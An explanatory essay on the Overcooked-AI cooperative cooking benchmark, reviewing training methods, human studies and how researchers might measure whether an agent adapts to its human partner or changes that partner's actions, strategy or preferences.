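# Cooperative cooking games as tests of human-AI coordination, and what they measure about an agent's effect on its human partner

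## The cooking game and the ways an agent can affect its partner

Overcooked (Ghost Town Games, 2016) is a cooperative video game in which cooks share a kitchen and prepare dishes against the clock. In 2019, researchers at UC Berkeley and Princeton built a simplified version, Overcooked-AI, in which a person can cook alongside a computer program. It is now a standard test of whether such a program, called an *agent*, can work with someone it has never played with. The usual measure of success is the number of soups the pair delivers, which doesn't directly measure how the agent affects the person. An agent may adapt to its human partner, or it may change what the partner does next, how the partner plans, or even what the partner likes. The game is simple enough that researchers can describe each of these cases fairly precisely.

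### From dispenser to serving counter

The kitchen is a grid of tiles. Some are floor, and the rest are counters, cooking pots, dispensers with an endless supply of ingredients or dishes, and a place to serve the food. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) keeps only three kinds of object: onions, dishes and soups. At every timestep each player picks one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact". What "interact" does depends on the tile in front of the player and on what the player is holding. In the version used in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021), a player can carry one item at a time, and a counter can hold one.

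To make a soup, a player with empty hands faces the onion dispenser and interacts with it to pick up an onion, then walks to the pot, faces it and interacts again to put the onion in. After the third onion, the pot starts to cook. This takes 20 timesteps, during which one of the players should fetch a dish. A player holding the empty dish picks up the soup by interacting with the finished pot, and delivers it by interacting with the serving counter. The soup then disappears from the game, and both players receive 20 points.

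That makes nine interactions plus the walking, and in many kitchens one cook could do all of it alone. In others this is impossible, for example when one player can reach only the dispensers and the other only the pot and the serving counter. The three onions and the dish then have to be passed across a counter between them. Each pass adds two interactions (put down, pick up), so the same soup takes seventeen.

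The details vary between versions, which matters when comparing scores. Strouse and colleagues had people cook tomato soup in games of 300 timesteps, or one minute, and a pot took 20 timesteps, or four seconds, to cook. In *VS-Bench* (2025), a test suite for AI models that take images as input, a player must start the pot with an extra interaction, cooking takes 5 timesteps, and the game lasts 50. The public software package, HumanCompatibleAI's *Overcooked-AI*, allows soups of up to three ingredients.

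### A game with one score for two players

In a two-player game with shared reward, both players act at each timestep, their two actions together determine what happens next, and both receive the same points. Each player follows a *policy*, a rule that gives the next action (or the odds of each action) from what the player has observed. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write the value of a pair of policies as

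$$J(\pi^1,\pi^2)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where π¹ and π² are the two policies, r is the shared reward at timestep t, and the 𝔼 stands for an average over everything that chance decides. The discount factor γ is a number just below 1 that makes later points count for less. Both Carroll and Strouse trained with γ at 0.99, so a soup that arrives at timestep 100 contributes about 7 points to J rather than 20. With γ set to 1 the sum is just the team score.

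J takes both players' policies and returns a single score for the team. A delivered soup earns the same 20 points no matter who carried the onions, even if one cook did everything while the other stood in a corner.

### How agents learn to play

Most of the agents are trained with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program plays a great many games and adjusts its policy towards whatever brought more reward. Researchers usually add small bonuses for the early steps of making a soup, because an agent that moves at random rarely finishes one. Strouse and colleagues, for example, gave one point for each tomato put in the pot. The methods differ mainly in which partner the agent trains with.

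In *self-play*, the partner is a copy of the agent. One algorithm controls both cooks and searches for the pair of policies with the highest J.

*Behaviour cloning* trains an agent to imitate recorded play, without using a reward. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing, kept between 12 and 17 long games per kitchen, and trained a small neural network to predict, from a description of the kitchen at that moment, which of the six actions the person took. The clones often kept walking into the same obstacle, so the team added a rule that a clone takes a random action after being stuck in one place for three timesteps.

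This kind of clone can serve as a *human model*, a program that stands in for the human partner. Carroll and colleagues made two for each kitchen from separate halves of the data. They trained an agent with the first, then tested it with the second as a mock human before testing it with real people.

*Zero-shot coordination* is the goal of playing well with a new partner straight away. In Hu and colleagues' narrow definition, several designers who know the game but cannot agree on a plan build agents separately, and the agents then meet once. Researchers who study cooking games use the term more loosely, for coordination with any partner the agent did not train with, including people. An easy test is *cross-play*, in which researchers pair agents from separate training runs and compare their score with each run's self-play score.

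In *fictitious co-play* (FCP), Strouse and colleagues first trained 32 agents in self-play from different random starting points and kept three snapshots of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and finished. They then froze these snapshots and trained a new agent with partners drawn from the pool. The separate runs supply different habits, such as which way to step when two cooks meet head-on, and the snapshots supply different levels of skill. Including the unfinished snapshots more than doubled the number of soups that the FCP agent and a cloned human delivered together, from an average of 4.7 per game to 10.6.

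### Why self-play can fail with people

Self-play without any human data produced very strong programs for chess, Go and poker, but it has trouble with the cooperative cooking game, partly because it loses a guarantee that holds in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other side's loss. If self-play converges in a zero-sum game, it converges to an equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither player can improve on alone. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) point out in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* that every equilibrium policy in these games is also a minimax policy, meaning that it secures the best result a player can be sure of against the worst possible opponent. A strange or clumsy opponent therefore can't leave the agent with less than that result.

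A human's mistake helps the agent in a competitive game but hurts it when the two share a reward. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent takes the branch that is worth 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative tree, the agent takes the branch that can lead to 8 points, but the human then makes the wrong choice and both get 1, the worst possible result.

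Coordination can fail even when the human makes no mistake, often because several ways of cooperating are equally good and the partners picked different ones. Lerer and Peysakhovich give the example of self-driving cars that learn in simulation never to hit each other, but drive on the wrong side of the road for the society they enter. Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on an arbitrary 1-point lever and scores perfectly with itself, but has a one in nine chance of matching a stranger trained the same way. The 0.9 lever is the sensible choice because it is the only one that two strangers can both single out, but self-play will never select it.

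Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argue that even with infinite compute and memory, self-play would not guarantee good performance with people, because nothing in the game selects the conventions that people happen to use. For example, two agents that invent a language from scratch will almost certainly not arrive at English. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) does recover some guarantees outside two-player zero-sum games, but only for games that are close to a set of head-to-head contests between each pair of players. The cooking game is about as far from that as a game can be, because both cooks earn the same 20 points.

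The evidence has shifted on how much of self-play agents' failure with new partners in the cooking game comes from clashing conventions. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents for each of the five original kitchens. In two kitchens, the agents did practically as well with each other as with themselves. In another, called Counter Circuit, the average score dropped from 163 in self-play to 59 in cross-play. The team then repeated the training but started each game from a situation that had come up when different agents played together. The agents still trained only with themselves, so they had no opportunity to agree on conventions with each other, but the cross-play score rose to 140. This suggests that much of the original failure occurred because a partner who moved a little differently created situations the agent had never seen.

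Gessler and colleagues tested agents with other agents, so their result does not settle how people would fare. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) comes closer because it includes a human study. Its method trains a single policy across a huge range of computer-generated kitchens, without a pool of partners. In the human study, this agent achieved better cooperation scores than population-based training, an older method in which several agents train with one another. Carroll and colleagues had written in 2019 that training on a wide enough set of situations might recover most of the lost performance. It is therefore too strong to say that self-play fails with people as a general rule, although it is not guaranteed to work and has often failed when the agent practised in only one kitchen.

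### Four effects on a partner

In a hypothetical kitchen, onions are on one side of the pot, at the end of a passage one tile wide, and tomatoes are the same distance away on the other side. Either soup is worth 20 points. A person who has always made onion soup is cooking with an agent.

At first the agent works around the cook. When she walks down the passage for an onion, the agent keeps clear until she is back and fetches a dish in the meantime. Only the agent adjusts. To confirm this, a researcher would check that the agent's moves depend on hers, while her choices are the same as with other partners. The score may well go up even though the cook hasn't changed. FCP is designed to produce this one-sided adaptation, since the partners in its pool are frozen and the new agent has to adapt to them.

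Now the agent stops in the passage, and the cook turns round and takes a tomato. The agent has changed her *next action*. This differs from working around her because her own behaviour has changed. In the same kitchen at the same point in the game, she would have taken an onion if the passage had been free. A single game contains only one of these two situations, so showing the effect requires comparing many games or many cooks. If she goes back to onions as soon as the agent moves, the effect lasted only while the agent was in the passage.

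Real players have met both kinds of partner. One participant told Strouse and colleagues that some partners seemed to know they had to move around the participant, while others seemed to get stuck until the participant got out of the way. Carroll and colleagues saw the second behavior in a ring-shaped kitchen, where self-play agents kept colliding with people until the person gave way. Effects on the other player's next action are extremely common and mostly harmless. For example, when one player puts two onions in a pot, adding a third becomes the obvious next move for the other.

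Suppose next that the agent leaves the passage and stays away, and the cook keeps fetching tomatoes for the rest of the game. Her *strategy* has changed. The observation that matters is what she does after the obstacle has gone, compared with a cook whose passage was free all along, and it should start from an empty pot, since two tomatoes already in the pot are reason enough to add a third. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, who set out to train agents for this kind of influence, use nearly the same case to explain it. They treat the partner's strategy as a hidden variable z, which governs what the person currently does and has a rule of change of its own:

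$$P^z(z' \mid s, a, z)$$

The partner's next strategy z′ depends on the situation s, the agent's action a and the partner's current strategy z. Blocking the onions now can therefore change choices the person makes much later, and an agent that tracks the person's strategy can stop blocking once that strategy has changed.

A new strategy says little about taste. The cook may like onions as much as ever and simply reckon that the agent will be back in the passage before long. It also takes no design on the agent's part. In a cramped kitchen, Carroll and colleagues observed, self-play agents insisted on one particular route for carrying out the soup, and people learned during the game to keep out of that corner. (They present these observations as speculation, not as measured results.)

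The last step is a change of *preference*. Suppose the cook plays on another day without the agent, when both dispensers are free and equally near, and onions and tomatoes earn the same reward. Her reasons for the tomato strategy no longer apply, so if she still takes tomatoes, she may want them for their own sake. Showing that her preference changed requires more evidence. She must have chosen onions under the same equal conditions before she met the agent. She must also choose tomatoes repeatedly, since a cook with no preference would pick them half the time. Finally, cooks who played just as long without any blocking must not have drifted towards tomatoes as well, because people can get bored of onions anyway.

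The requirement that both options earn equal points is easy to underrate. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen in which tomato soup takes many extra moves, and a person who dislikes onions and fetches tomatoes anyway. Giving up points for tomatoes is decent evidence of a preference, but the person already had that preference, so the agent didn't cause it. Someone who takes onions in the same kitchen reveals almost nothing about their preference, because they may like onions or may just want the points.

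The choice of partner limits which of these effects an experiment can detect. The clones that Carroll and colleagues built choose each action from the current state of the kitchen and have no memory of earlier timesteps. If the agent blocks such a clone, the clone may well take a tomato. But once the passage is clear and everything is back where it was, the odds of its next action are the same as before the blocking. A simulation with such a partner therefore cannot produce a lasting change of strategy, let alone of preference.

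## Overcooked-AI and what its score measures

Carroll and colleagues built Overcooked-AI to test the hypothesis that agents trained only with other agents will coordinate badly with people, and that using human data in training will help. They scored each pair by the points it earned in 400 timesteps and used that total as a proxy for the pair's ability to coordinate. Researchers still use their kitchen layouts and their score. Most now add a questionnaire, and a typical human study has a few dozen people play short games with several agents in turn.

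### The five original kitchens

Each kitchen map, or *layout*, poses a different coordination problem.

- *Cramped Room* is a small kitchen that both cooks share. They bump into each other easily, so the difficulty lies in movement.
- *Asymmetric Advantages* gives each cook a separate work area, with two pots in the middle that both can reach. One cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver. Each can make soup alone, but the pair earns more by dividing the work that way.
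- *Coordination Ring* is a narrow loop with the onions, dishes and serving counter in one corner and the pots in the opposite one. Both cooks travel back and forth, and they block each other if one goes clockwise and the other anticlockwise.
- *Forced Coordination* separates the cooks so that neither can deliver a soup alone. They can't collide, but they need a joint plan for what to pass across and when.
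- *Counter Circuit* is a loop around a long counter. A cook can carry onions all the way round, but it is better to pass them over the counter towards the pot, which isn't obvious at first.

Forced Coordination is the only one of the five in which any score above zero proves that both cooks contributed. In the others, one busy cook can earn a respectable total. When Carroll's team collected human games, they discarded pairs who scored less than roughly what one person could earn alone. Over about 1,200 timesteps, that cut-off was 220 points in Cramped Room, 280 in Asymmetric Advantages and 150 in Coordination Ring. Scaled down to 400 timesteps, the Cramped Room figure is about 73 points, or between three and four soups. (Gessler and colleagues have since argued that these kitchens are a poor test of coordination for other reasons too.)

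### Clones for training and clones for testing

The human games came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs, and 76 games remained after the exclusions. Carroll and colleagues trained clones on these games. The clones mostly played about as well as an average person in the first three kitchens, but clearly worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

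The team trained five clones on each half of the data, then hand-picked one for training agents and one for testing them. They chose a test clone that scored slightly higher than the training clone because they expected a real person to outplay an imitation. If the same clone had been used for both, an agent could have done well just by learning that clone's quirks. The team did train one agent with the test clone as a "gold standard", and its score shows roughly how well any agent could do with that partner.

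The comparison included two agents trained without human data, one through self-play and the other through population-based training with a group of three. Another agent learned by playing with the training clone. The team also tested the training clone itself as a partner.

In most kitchens, an agent that trained with a competent clone from the start never learned to cook. The clone delivered soups by itself and the agent shared the reward, so the agent let the clone do the work. The researchers avoided this by starting the agent in self-play and gradually replacing the copy of itself with the clone. The Forced Coordination kitchen didn't need this change because the clone couldn't score there without help.

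The team then ran 100 games for each pairing and repeated the training five times. The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with themselves, but with the test clone they struggled to match even the training clone's score. The clone-trained agent beat both of them and came closer to the gold standard. The test clone's weak cooking can't explain the whole gap, because the gold-standard agent scored much higher with the same partner.

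A planning program failed in a similar way. It recomputed the best joint plan for both cooks after every step, which was feasible in only two kitchens. With the test clone, its score dropped far below the gold standard, apparently because its plans relied on the partner moving optimally, while people and their clones are much slower. This problem was solved when the planner used the exact test clone as its model of the partner. When it used the training clone instead, it got stuck in loops and sometimes scored almost nothing.

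### Weaker results with real people

For the human test, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person played one game of 400 timesteps in every kitchen, always with the same type of agent: self-play, population-trained or clone-trained. The clone-trained agent scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other agents in the remaining two. Across all kitchens, it scored significantly higher than both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained one (p < .01), where p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the agents were equally good. In some cases, people scored significantly higher with it than pairs of people did together.

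The result depends somewhat on which games are included. In many games, the participant made no real attempt to cook. They watched the agent, got in its way and seemed to be testing where it would fail, since they knew it was an AI. The team removed 41 games after inspecting the data. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over the self-play agent just missed significance (p = .06). Removing them is reasonable in a study of teamwork, but they would be among the most interesting recordings for a study of influence, because the participants were plainly reacting to the agent.

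The advantage was also smaller than with the test clone. The team guesses that real people worked out how to get a good performance from an awkward partner, which the clone could not do. The clone-trained agent gains less from this because it gives people less to work around.

If the guess is right, the self-play agent gets credit for work that the person did. Two agents could reach 100 points, one by adapting to the person and the other by being so rigid that the person adapts to it.

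The experiment didn't test this explanation, and others are possible. The human study used earlier versions of the agents, trained with slightly different settings. The team later improved the settings and updated the simulations, but didn't repeat the human study. The clones also imitated people poorly in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so the agent had practised there with partners that didn't play like people. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agent had learned to leave most of the hard work to its partner when it started from one of the two positions.

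The team also measured how well each model predicted what people did in the games with agents. The clones predicted people decently and the self-play agents poorly, but these figures are averages over all the games. Splitting them into early and late play would have shown whether people drifted towards the behaviour that self-play agents were trained alongside. Such a drift would be fairly direct evidence that the people had adapted.

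### Four recent human studies

In 2019 each participant played with one type of agent. Participants now commonly play with several, which lets researchers compare how the same person does with different agents.

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, start with a program that has learned to imitate many different cooperative partners. Each partner corresponds to a list of 16 numbers. An *adversary*, a second program, searches these numbers for partners that expose the agent's weaknesses. It tries to maximise the agent's *regret*, which in the notation of the team score J is

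$$\text{Regret}(\pi_P,\pi_C)=J(\pi_P,\pi_P)-J(\pi_P,\pi_C)$$

where π_P is the partner and π_C the agent in training. A partner that just stands in a corner scores nothing with itself either, so it produces no regret and the adversary has no reason to pick it. The partners it does pick can cook well with a copy of themselves, but not yet with the agent.

Forty people each played six rounds, each with a different agent. The study used Counter Circuit and a newer kitchen, Multi-Strategy Counter, where cooks can choose between onions and tomatoes. In the newer kitchen, the method scored 38% higher than the previous best method. In Counter Circuit, the two methods did not differ significantly, perhaps because both were close to the highest possible score. The p-values for the newer kitchen go down to about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which is very hard to get from 40 people who play each agent at most once. The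 test may have used a unit of analysis smaller than a person, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the p-values.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create varied training partners by penalising each one for coming close to a chosen situation, such as standing at a certain spot, so that it learns another way to do the job. The agent trains with many of these partners and with copies of itself, and is not told what each partner is avoiding. In the human study, 40 people played 60-second games in the five original kitchens, and this agent had the highest average score in all of them. The team divided each score by the score of a self-play pair in the same kitchen, which puts the kitchens on one scale but does not show how many soups were delivered. A value of 0.5 means 79 points in Counter Circuit and about 144 in Coordination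 Ring.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines varied partners with varied kitchens, each of which had helped on its own. It uses fictitious co-play, training both the partners and the new agent across a huge range of computer-generated kitchens. The new agent also learns to predict the kitchen's state one timestep later, which requires it to anticipate its partner. The researchers randomly assigned 73 people to Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, where each person played one 200-timestep game with each of six agents. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had.

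These encounters are all brief, but *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) gave people much longer with each partner. CooT, short for Coordination Transformer, is a small neural network of the kind used in language models. It takes in the current situation and a record of the last five games with its current partner, then predicts the best action to take with that partner. It learned to do this from simulated partners with hidden preferences, such as one that loses points for picking up dishes. The network doesn't change during play, so anything it "learns" about a partner from one game to the next is in the record.

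Thirty-six people played eight consecutive games with CooT and eight with each of three other agents, all in the Coordination Ring layout. Pairs with CooT averaged 63.5 points per game, while pairs with the other agents averaged 53.0, 51.0 and 40.5. CooT's lead over the second-best agent was about half the value of one soup. Half of the participants picked CooT as the best partner.

| Study | People | Games per person | Kitchens | What the team measured in play | What people rated |
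|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 40 | 6, each with a different agent | Counter Circuit, Multi-Strategy Counter | Team score | 3 statements |
| Wang and colleagues | 36 | 32, in blocks of 8 with each of 4 agents | Coordination Ring | Team score | Collaboration, adaptivity, ranking, free comments |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | 60-second games with several agents | All five original kitchens | Normalised score, collisions per delivery | Fluency of coordination |
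| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 6, one with each agent | Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit | Team score | 7 statements |

All four teams varied the order in which people met the agents. This stops practice from favouring any one agent, but it also averages out any effect an agent has on how people play afterwards. If an agent leaves people with a new habit, the habit should turn up in their next game, with the next agent. Sorting the games by the previous partner would give a crude *transfer test*, a test of how someone behaves with a new partner, or alone, after playing with the agent. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 60 games came straight after a game with any given agent, which is a small sample but might reveal a large effect.

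### People rate the agent, not themselves

Zhang and colleagues used the longest questionnaire, which they took from the earlier cross-environment study. After every game, people rated seven statements on a five-point scale. Four were about the agent's conduct: whether it adapted to the person, was consistent, took human-like actions and frequently got in the way. Another was about its ability to coordinate with the person. The last two were about the person's feelings, covering whether the agent's behaviour was frustrating and whether they enjoyed playing with it. People rated the new agent higher than its rivals for adapting, and lower for being frustrating and getting in the way.

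The statement about getting in the way comes closest to measuring the agent's effect on the person, because a blocked cook has to wait or go around. But someone who quickly learned to keep clear of the agent could truthfully answer that it rarely got in the way. Frustration may also fade once the person gives up on a route that the agent keeps blocking. A good rating on either statement could therefore mean that the agent adapted or that people learned to avoid it.

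Enjoyment is a kind of preference, since people who enjoyed a partner would presumably choose it again. But it doesn't show whether playing with that partner changed what they like about cooking, such as which of two ingredients they would pick if both earned the same score.

Chaudhary and colleagues used three of the same statements, about whether the agent was adaptive, human-like or frustrating. Kang and colleagues asked for a single seven-point rating of how smoothly the collaboration went. Wang and colleagues had people rate the agents' collaboration and adaptivity and rank the agents by their ability to cooperate. CooT came first on both ratings, though its lead in adaptivity was small (3.1, against 2.9 for the runner-up).

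None of the reported items measures whether the person changed. Researchers could easily add "I adapted to the agent" beside "The agent adapted to me", or ask people whether they would play the same way with their next partner. But they would need to check the answers against behaviour, because people are not very reliable judges of who adapted.

The free-text comments that Wang and colleagues collected illustrate this. One of their agents was trained purely by behaviour cloning, on the same kind of games as CooT. Like Carroll's clones, it has no memory, so its policy was the same in the eighth game as in the first. Yet one participant wrote that it acted stupid at first but "learns very fast". Another thought that by the last round it had figured out the participant's habit of putting onions on the middle table. These participants were either seeing the effect of their own adjustments or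 reading a pattern into chance.

The team had a language model pick out the comments that mentioned adaptation, then checked its choices by hand. Nine of the 36 comments on CooT mentioned it, compared with three of the 36 on the imitation agent. The difference suggests that people noticed something real about CooT, although some of them would probably have reported adaptation in any partner.

Counting collisions avoids the problem of self-report. Kang and colleagues found that their agent had the fewest collisions with people per delivered soup, and took this as a sign that it adapts flexibly to different people. But collisions can fall because either cook gives way, and with Carroll's self-play agents, the person gave way. To find out who yielded, a researcher would have to record which cook stopped or turned just before they would have collided.

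### Who adapted when the score goes up

Suppose a person and an agent earn 40 points in their first game together and 80 in their eighth. Write A₁ and H₁ for the policies of the agent and the human in the first game, and A₈ and H₈ for their policies in the eighth. The rise in the score then splits into two parts:

$$J(A_8,H_8)-J(A_1,H_1)=\underbrace{J(A_8,H_1)-J(A_1,H_1)}_{\text{agent's change}}+\underbrace{J(A_8,H_8)-J(A_8,H_1)}_{\text{person's change}}$$

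The rise from 40 to 80 doesn't show how much the agent's change contributed and how much the person's did. Separating the two requires J(A₈, H₁), the score of the adapted agent with the person as she was at the start, but nobody played that game. If that score would have been 80, the agent's change accounts for the whole rise, and if it would have been 40, the person's change does. A longer run of games with the same pair doesn't help, because both players can change from each game to the next.

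Each change may also raise the score only when combined with the other. If both cooks switch from anticlockwise to clockwise, the adapted agent would constantly collide with the original person, and J(A₈, H₁) might even be below 40. In that case it makes little sense to divide the 40 extra points between the two changes, though one can still ask who switched first.

The partners in the main simulations by Wang and colleagues have fixed preferences and do not react to the agent, so any gain in score beyond chance variation comes from the agent. In Coordination Ring, CooT averaged 29.6 points in the first game with such a partner and 39.6 over the first five games. When the team switched partway through to a partner with a different preference, CooT needed between one and six games to reach its usual score. This is good evidence that CooT can adapt, but it doesn't establish how much of its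 success with people came from adapting, because people adapt too, as the team points out. The human scores they report are averages over the eight games.

CooT's design would make it unusually easy to separate the person's adaptation from the agent's. Everything the agent has learned about a partner over several games is in the record, so emptying the record after the eighth game turns A₈ back into A₁. If the person doesn't know about the reset, the ninth game gives an estimate of J(A₁, H₈), the score of the original agent with the experienced person. A score near 80 would mean that she no longer needs the agent's adaptation to do well. A fall back to 40 would mean that her own changes helped little without the agent's. The start of that game is the most informative part, since she may soon notice the difference and adjust again.

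Another option is to test a separate group of people and empty the record before every game. The agent would stay at A₁ throughout, so any steady improvement would have to come from the people. Game-by-game scores for the imitation agent would serve a similar purpose without a new experiment. That comparison would be rougher, because the imitation agent is a worse partner and people may learn different things from it.

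Even when the person has clearly improved, the improvement can come from general practice or from adjusting to a particular agent. Only seven of the 36 participants had played the original video game, so most of them probably got better at the controls and at planning a soup regardless of their partner. To separate the two effects, everyone could play one game with the same unfamiliar partner before and after the eight games. If the improvement came only from practice, people who had played with different agents should improve about equally. The agents made the difference if each group instead keeps the habits that suited its own agent.

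The most direct evidence would come from the person's choices. Zhang and colleagues did an analysis of this kind for their agent, with simulated partners. They collected situations that the agent had met many times with partners at an early, middle or late stage of training, and checked whether its actions depended on the partner's stage. For a situation s, they computed the *mutual information* between the agent's action A and the partner's stage Z:

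$$I(A;Z\mid S=s)=\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{z}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(a\mid s,z)\,\|\,\bar{\pi}(a\mid s)\big)$$

Here π(a | s, z) is the probability of each action in state s with a partner at stage z, π̄ is the average over the three stages, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities departs from the other. The result is zero if the agent acts the same way with partners at every stage. In all five original kitchens, it was well above its value when the partners' labels were shuffled. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent is holding an onion, one pot needs one more onion, and a nearer pot needs two. With a skilled partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot, presumably because it can rely on the partner to finish filling it. With an unskilled partner, it tends to fill the other pot so that at least one soup starts cooking.

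The same calculation works with the roles reversed. Let A be the person's action and Z the agent she is playing with. If researchers assign agents at random and the value is reliably above chance, the agents are changing people's next actions. The original analysis used thousands of simulated games, but each person played only one game of 200 timesteps with each agent, so researchers would have to pool similar situations. For example, they could take every time a person in Coordination Ring picks up an onion with both directions free, and count how often people go clockwise. Repeating the count afterwards with a neutral partner would show whether people were only reacting to the agent while it was there or kept the strategy once it was gone.

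## OvercookedV2 and ChefBench: kitchens that demand more adaptation

Counting how often people go clockwise is informative only if both directions work about equally well. If one is clearly better, nearly everyone will take it, whoever their partner is. Gessler and colleagues argue that most of the original kitchens have a straightforward solution and few good alternatives. They built OvercookedV2, a new version of the game in which partners have more to work out. ChefBench, an extended cooking game from Carnegie Mellon University, followed in August 2026.

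### Unfamiliar situations and clashing plans

Two agents from separate training runs can do badly together for several reasons. One may be poorly trained. Their plans may clash, for example if they go round a ring in opposite directions. Or their plans may fit together, but one agent arrives a step late or leaves a dish in an odd place, and the other has never seen that situation and stops doing anything useful.

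Gessler and colleagues use a small guessing game to isolate the problem of unfamiliar situations. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two light bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights up for a cat and an odd-numbered one that lights up for a dog. The other player, Bob, sees which bulb is on and guesses the animal. Both players gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong.

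It makes no difference which button Alice presses, so the players have nothing to agree on. Agents trained in self-play still failed with new partners, because each Alice had settled on particular buttons and her Bob had never learned what the other bulbs meant. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

The researchers call this a problem of *state coverage*. A state is a complete description of the game at one moment, and training covers only the states the agent encounters.

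### Starting from other pairs' games

To find out how much of the trouble in the cooking game comes from state coverage, Gessler and colleagues changed where the training games begin. For each kitchen, they took ten agents with different random starting points and repeated the following steps ten times:

1. Every agent plays some games with every other agent. The program saves every tenth state from these games in a shared pool.
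2. Each agent then trains in self-play, but each game starts from a random state in the pool. An agent might begin with an onion already lying on a counter where it would never have put one.
3. The program empties the pool, and the partly trained agents play each other again to refill it.

The total amount of training was the same as for ten ordinary self-play agents. Afterwards, each pairing played 500 games.

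| Kitchen | Ordinary training: with itself | Ordinary training: with others | Pool training: with itself | Pool training: with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Forced Coordination, pool training nearly closed the gap. The averages for Counter Circuit don't show how much the pairs varied. With ordinary training, some scored as well as an agent playing with a copy of itself, while others delivered almost nothing. With pool training, no pair failed completely.

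The results in Coordination Ring are less clear. The score with other agents doubled, but the score with a copy also rose because some agents found a more efficient way to play. The gap between the two scores fell from 118 points to 71. Poor state coverage probably caused many of the failures, but it doesn't explain all of them in this kitchen.

The experiment also has a weakness, because the pool came from the same ten agents that later played together. Each agent had therefore practised in the kinds of situations its test partners create. A partner from outside the group might still create unfamiliar situations.

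The pool of saved states may even have spread conventions. Each saved state includes where both cooks are and which way they are facing. If most of the ten agents go clockwise, many saved states show cooks halfway through a clockwise trip, and all ten agents then practise finishing it. Gessler and colleagues write that separate training prevents shared conventions from forming. It does prevent two agents from learning a convention by playing together, but conventions might still spread through the saved states. Testing the agents with others from outside the group would address both concerns.

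### Is the original game still useful with people?

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so neither has anything to tell the other. Each can work out a good joint plan from the current state and play its own part. They fail only if their plans clash straight away. An agent that copes with unusual situations can therefore score well with strangers without learning anything about them.

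The team also tried cooking with the agents in the public online demo that Carroll's group provides. Even in Cramped Room, an agent could break down if the person put plates on several counters. Some agents stood in a corner and others kept putting down and picking up the same onion, although they already had all the skills needed to make the next soup.

For research with people, this is as much a reason to keep the original game as to drop it, because an assistant that freezes when someone leaves a plate in the wrong place isn't much use. People also differ in skill and strategy far more than ten agents trained by the same method, so they create more of these situations. Gessler and colleagues accept that this variety made the original game a challenging test with unfamiliar partners. They provide an interface for people to play OvercookedV2 but leave tests with people to future work.

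Recent studies in the original kitchens can still show which agent people score better with. But an agent that outscores other agents in Counter Circuit may be good at reading its partner, or it may just never freeze. Zhang's team partly separated these explanations by checking whether their agent acted differently in the same situation with partners of different skill.

An agent that freezes also affects its human partner, who has to take over its work and may keep doing everything herself even after it starts moving again. Her strategy has really changed, but the change shows only that people stop relying on a partner that has broken down.

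### A recipe that only one cook can see

In OvercookedV2, each cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen, up to two tiles away in the main experiments. The game picks a recipe at random, and a tile displays it to any cook close enough to see it. The cooks can also start in random places. A correct soup still earns 20 points, but a wrong one can now lose 20. In the hardest kitchens, the recipe may change after every correct delivery.

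Hiding information would achieve little without the randomness. If every game had the same recipe and starting positions, a pair could memorise one long sequence of moves, and neither cook would need to watch the other. The penalty is needed because, with two possible recipes, a cook who doesn't know the right one could alternate between them and be correct half the time. With the penalty, this earns nothing on average.

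In the new version of Asymmetric Advantages, the cooks still have separate work areas, but there are now two ingredients, onions and broccoli. Each soup takes three ingredients in any combination, which makes four possible recipes. In one variant, only the cook on the right can see the recipe, so the cook on the left has to wait and learn it by watching what goes into the pot. Gessler and colleagues describe the cook on the right as "demoing" the recipe.

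Suppose all four recipes are equally likely and the cook on the right adds the ingredients in random order. The cook on the left could reason like this:

| Seen so far | 3 onions | 2 onions, 1 broccoli | 1 onion, 2 broccoli | 3 broccoli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Onion | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Onion, onion | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

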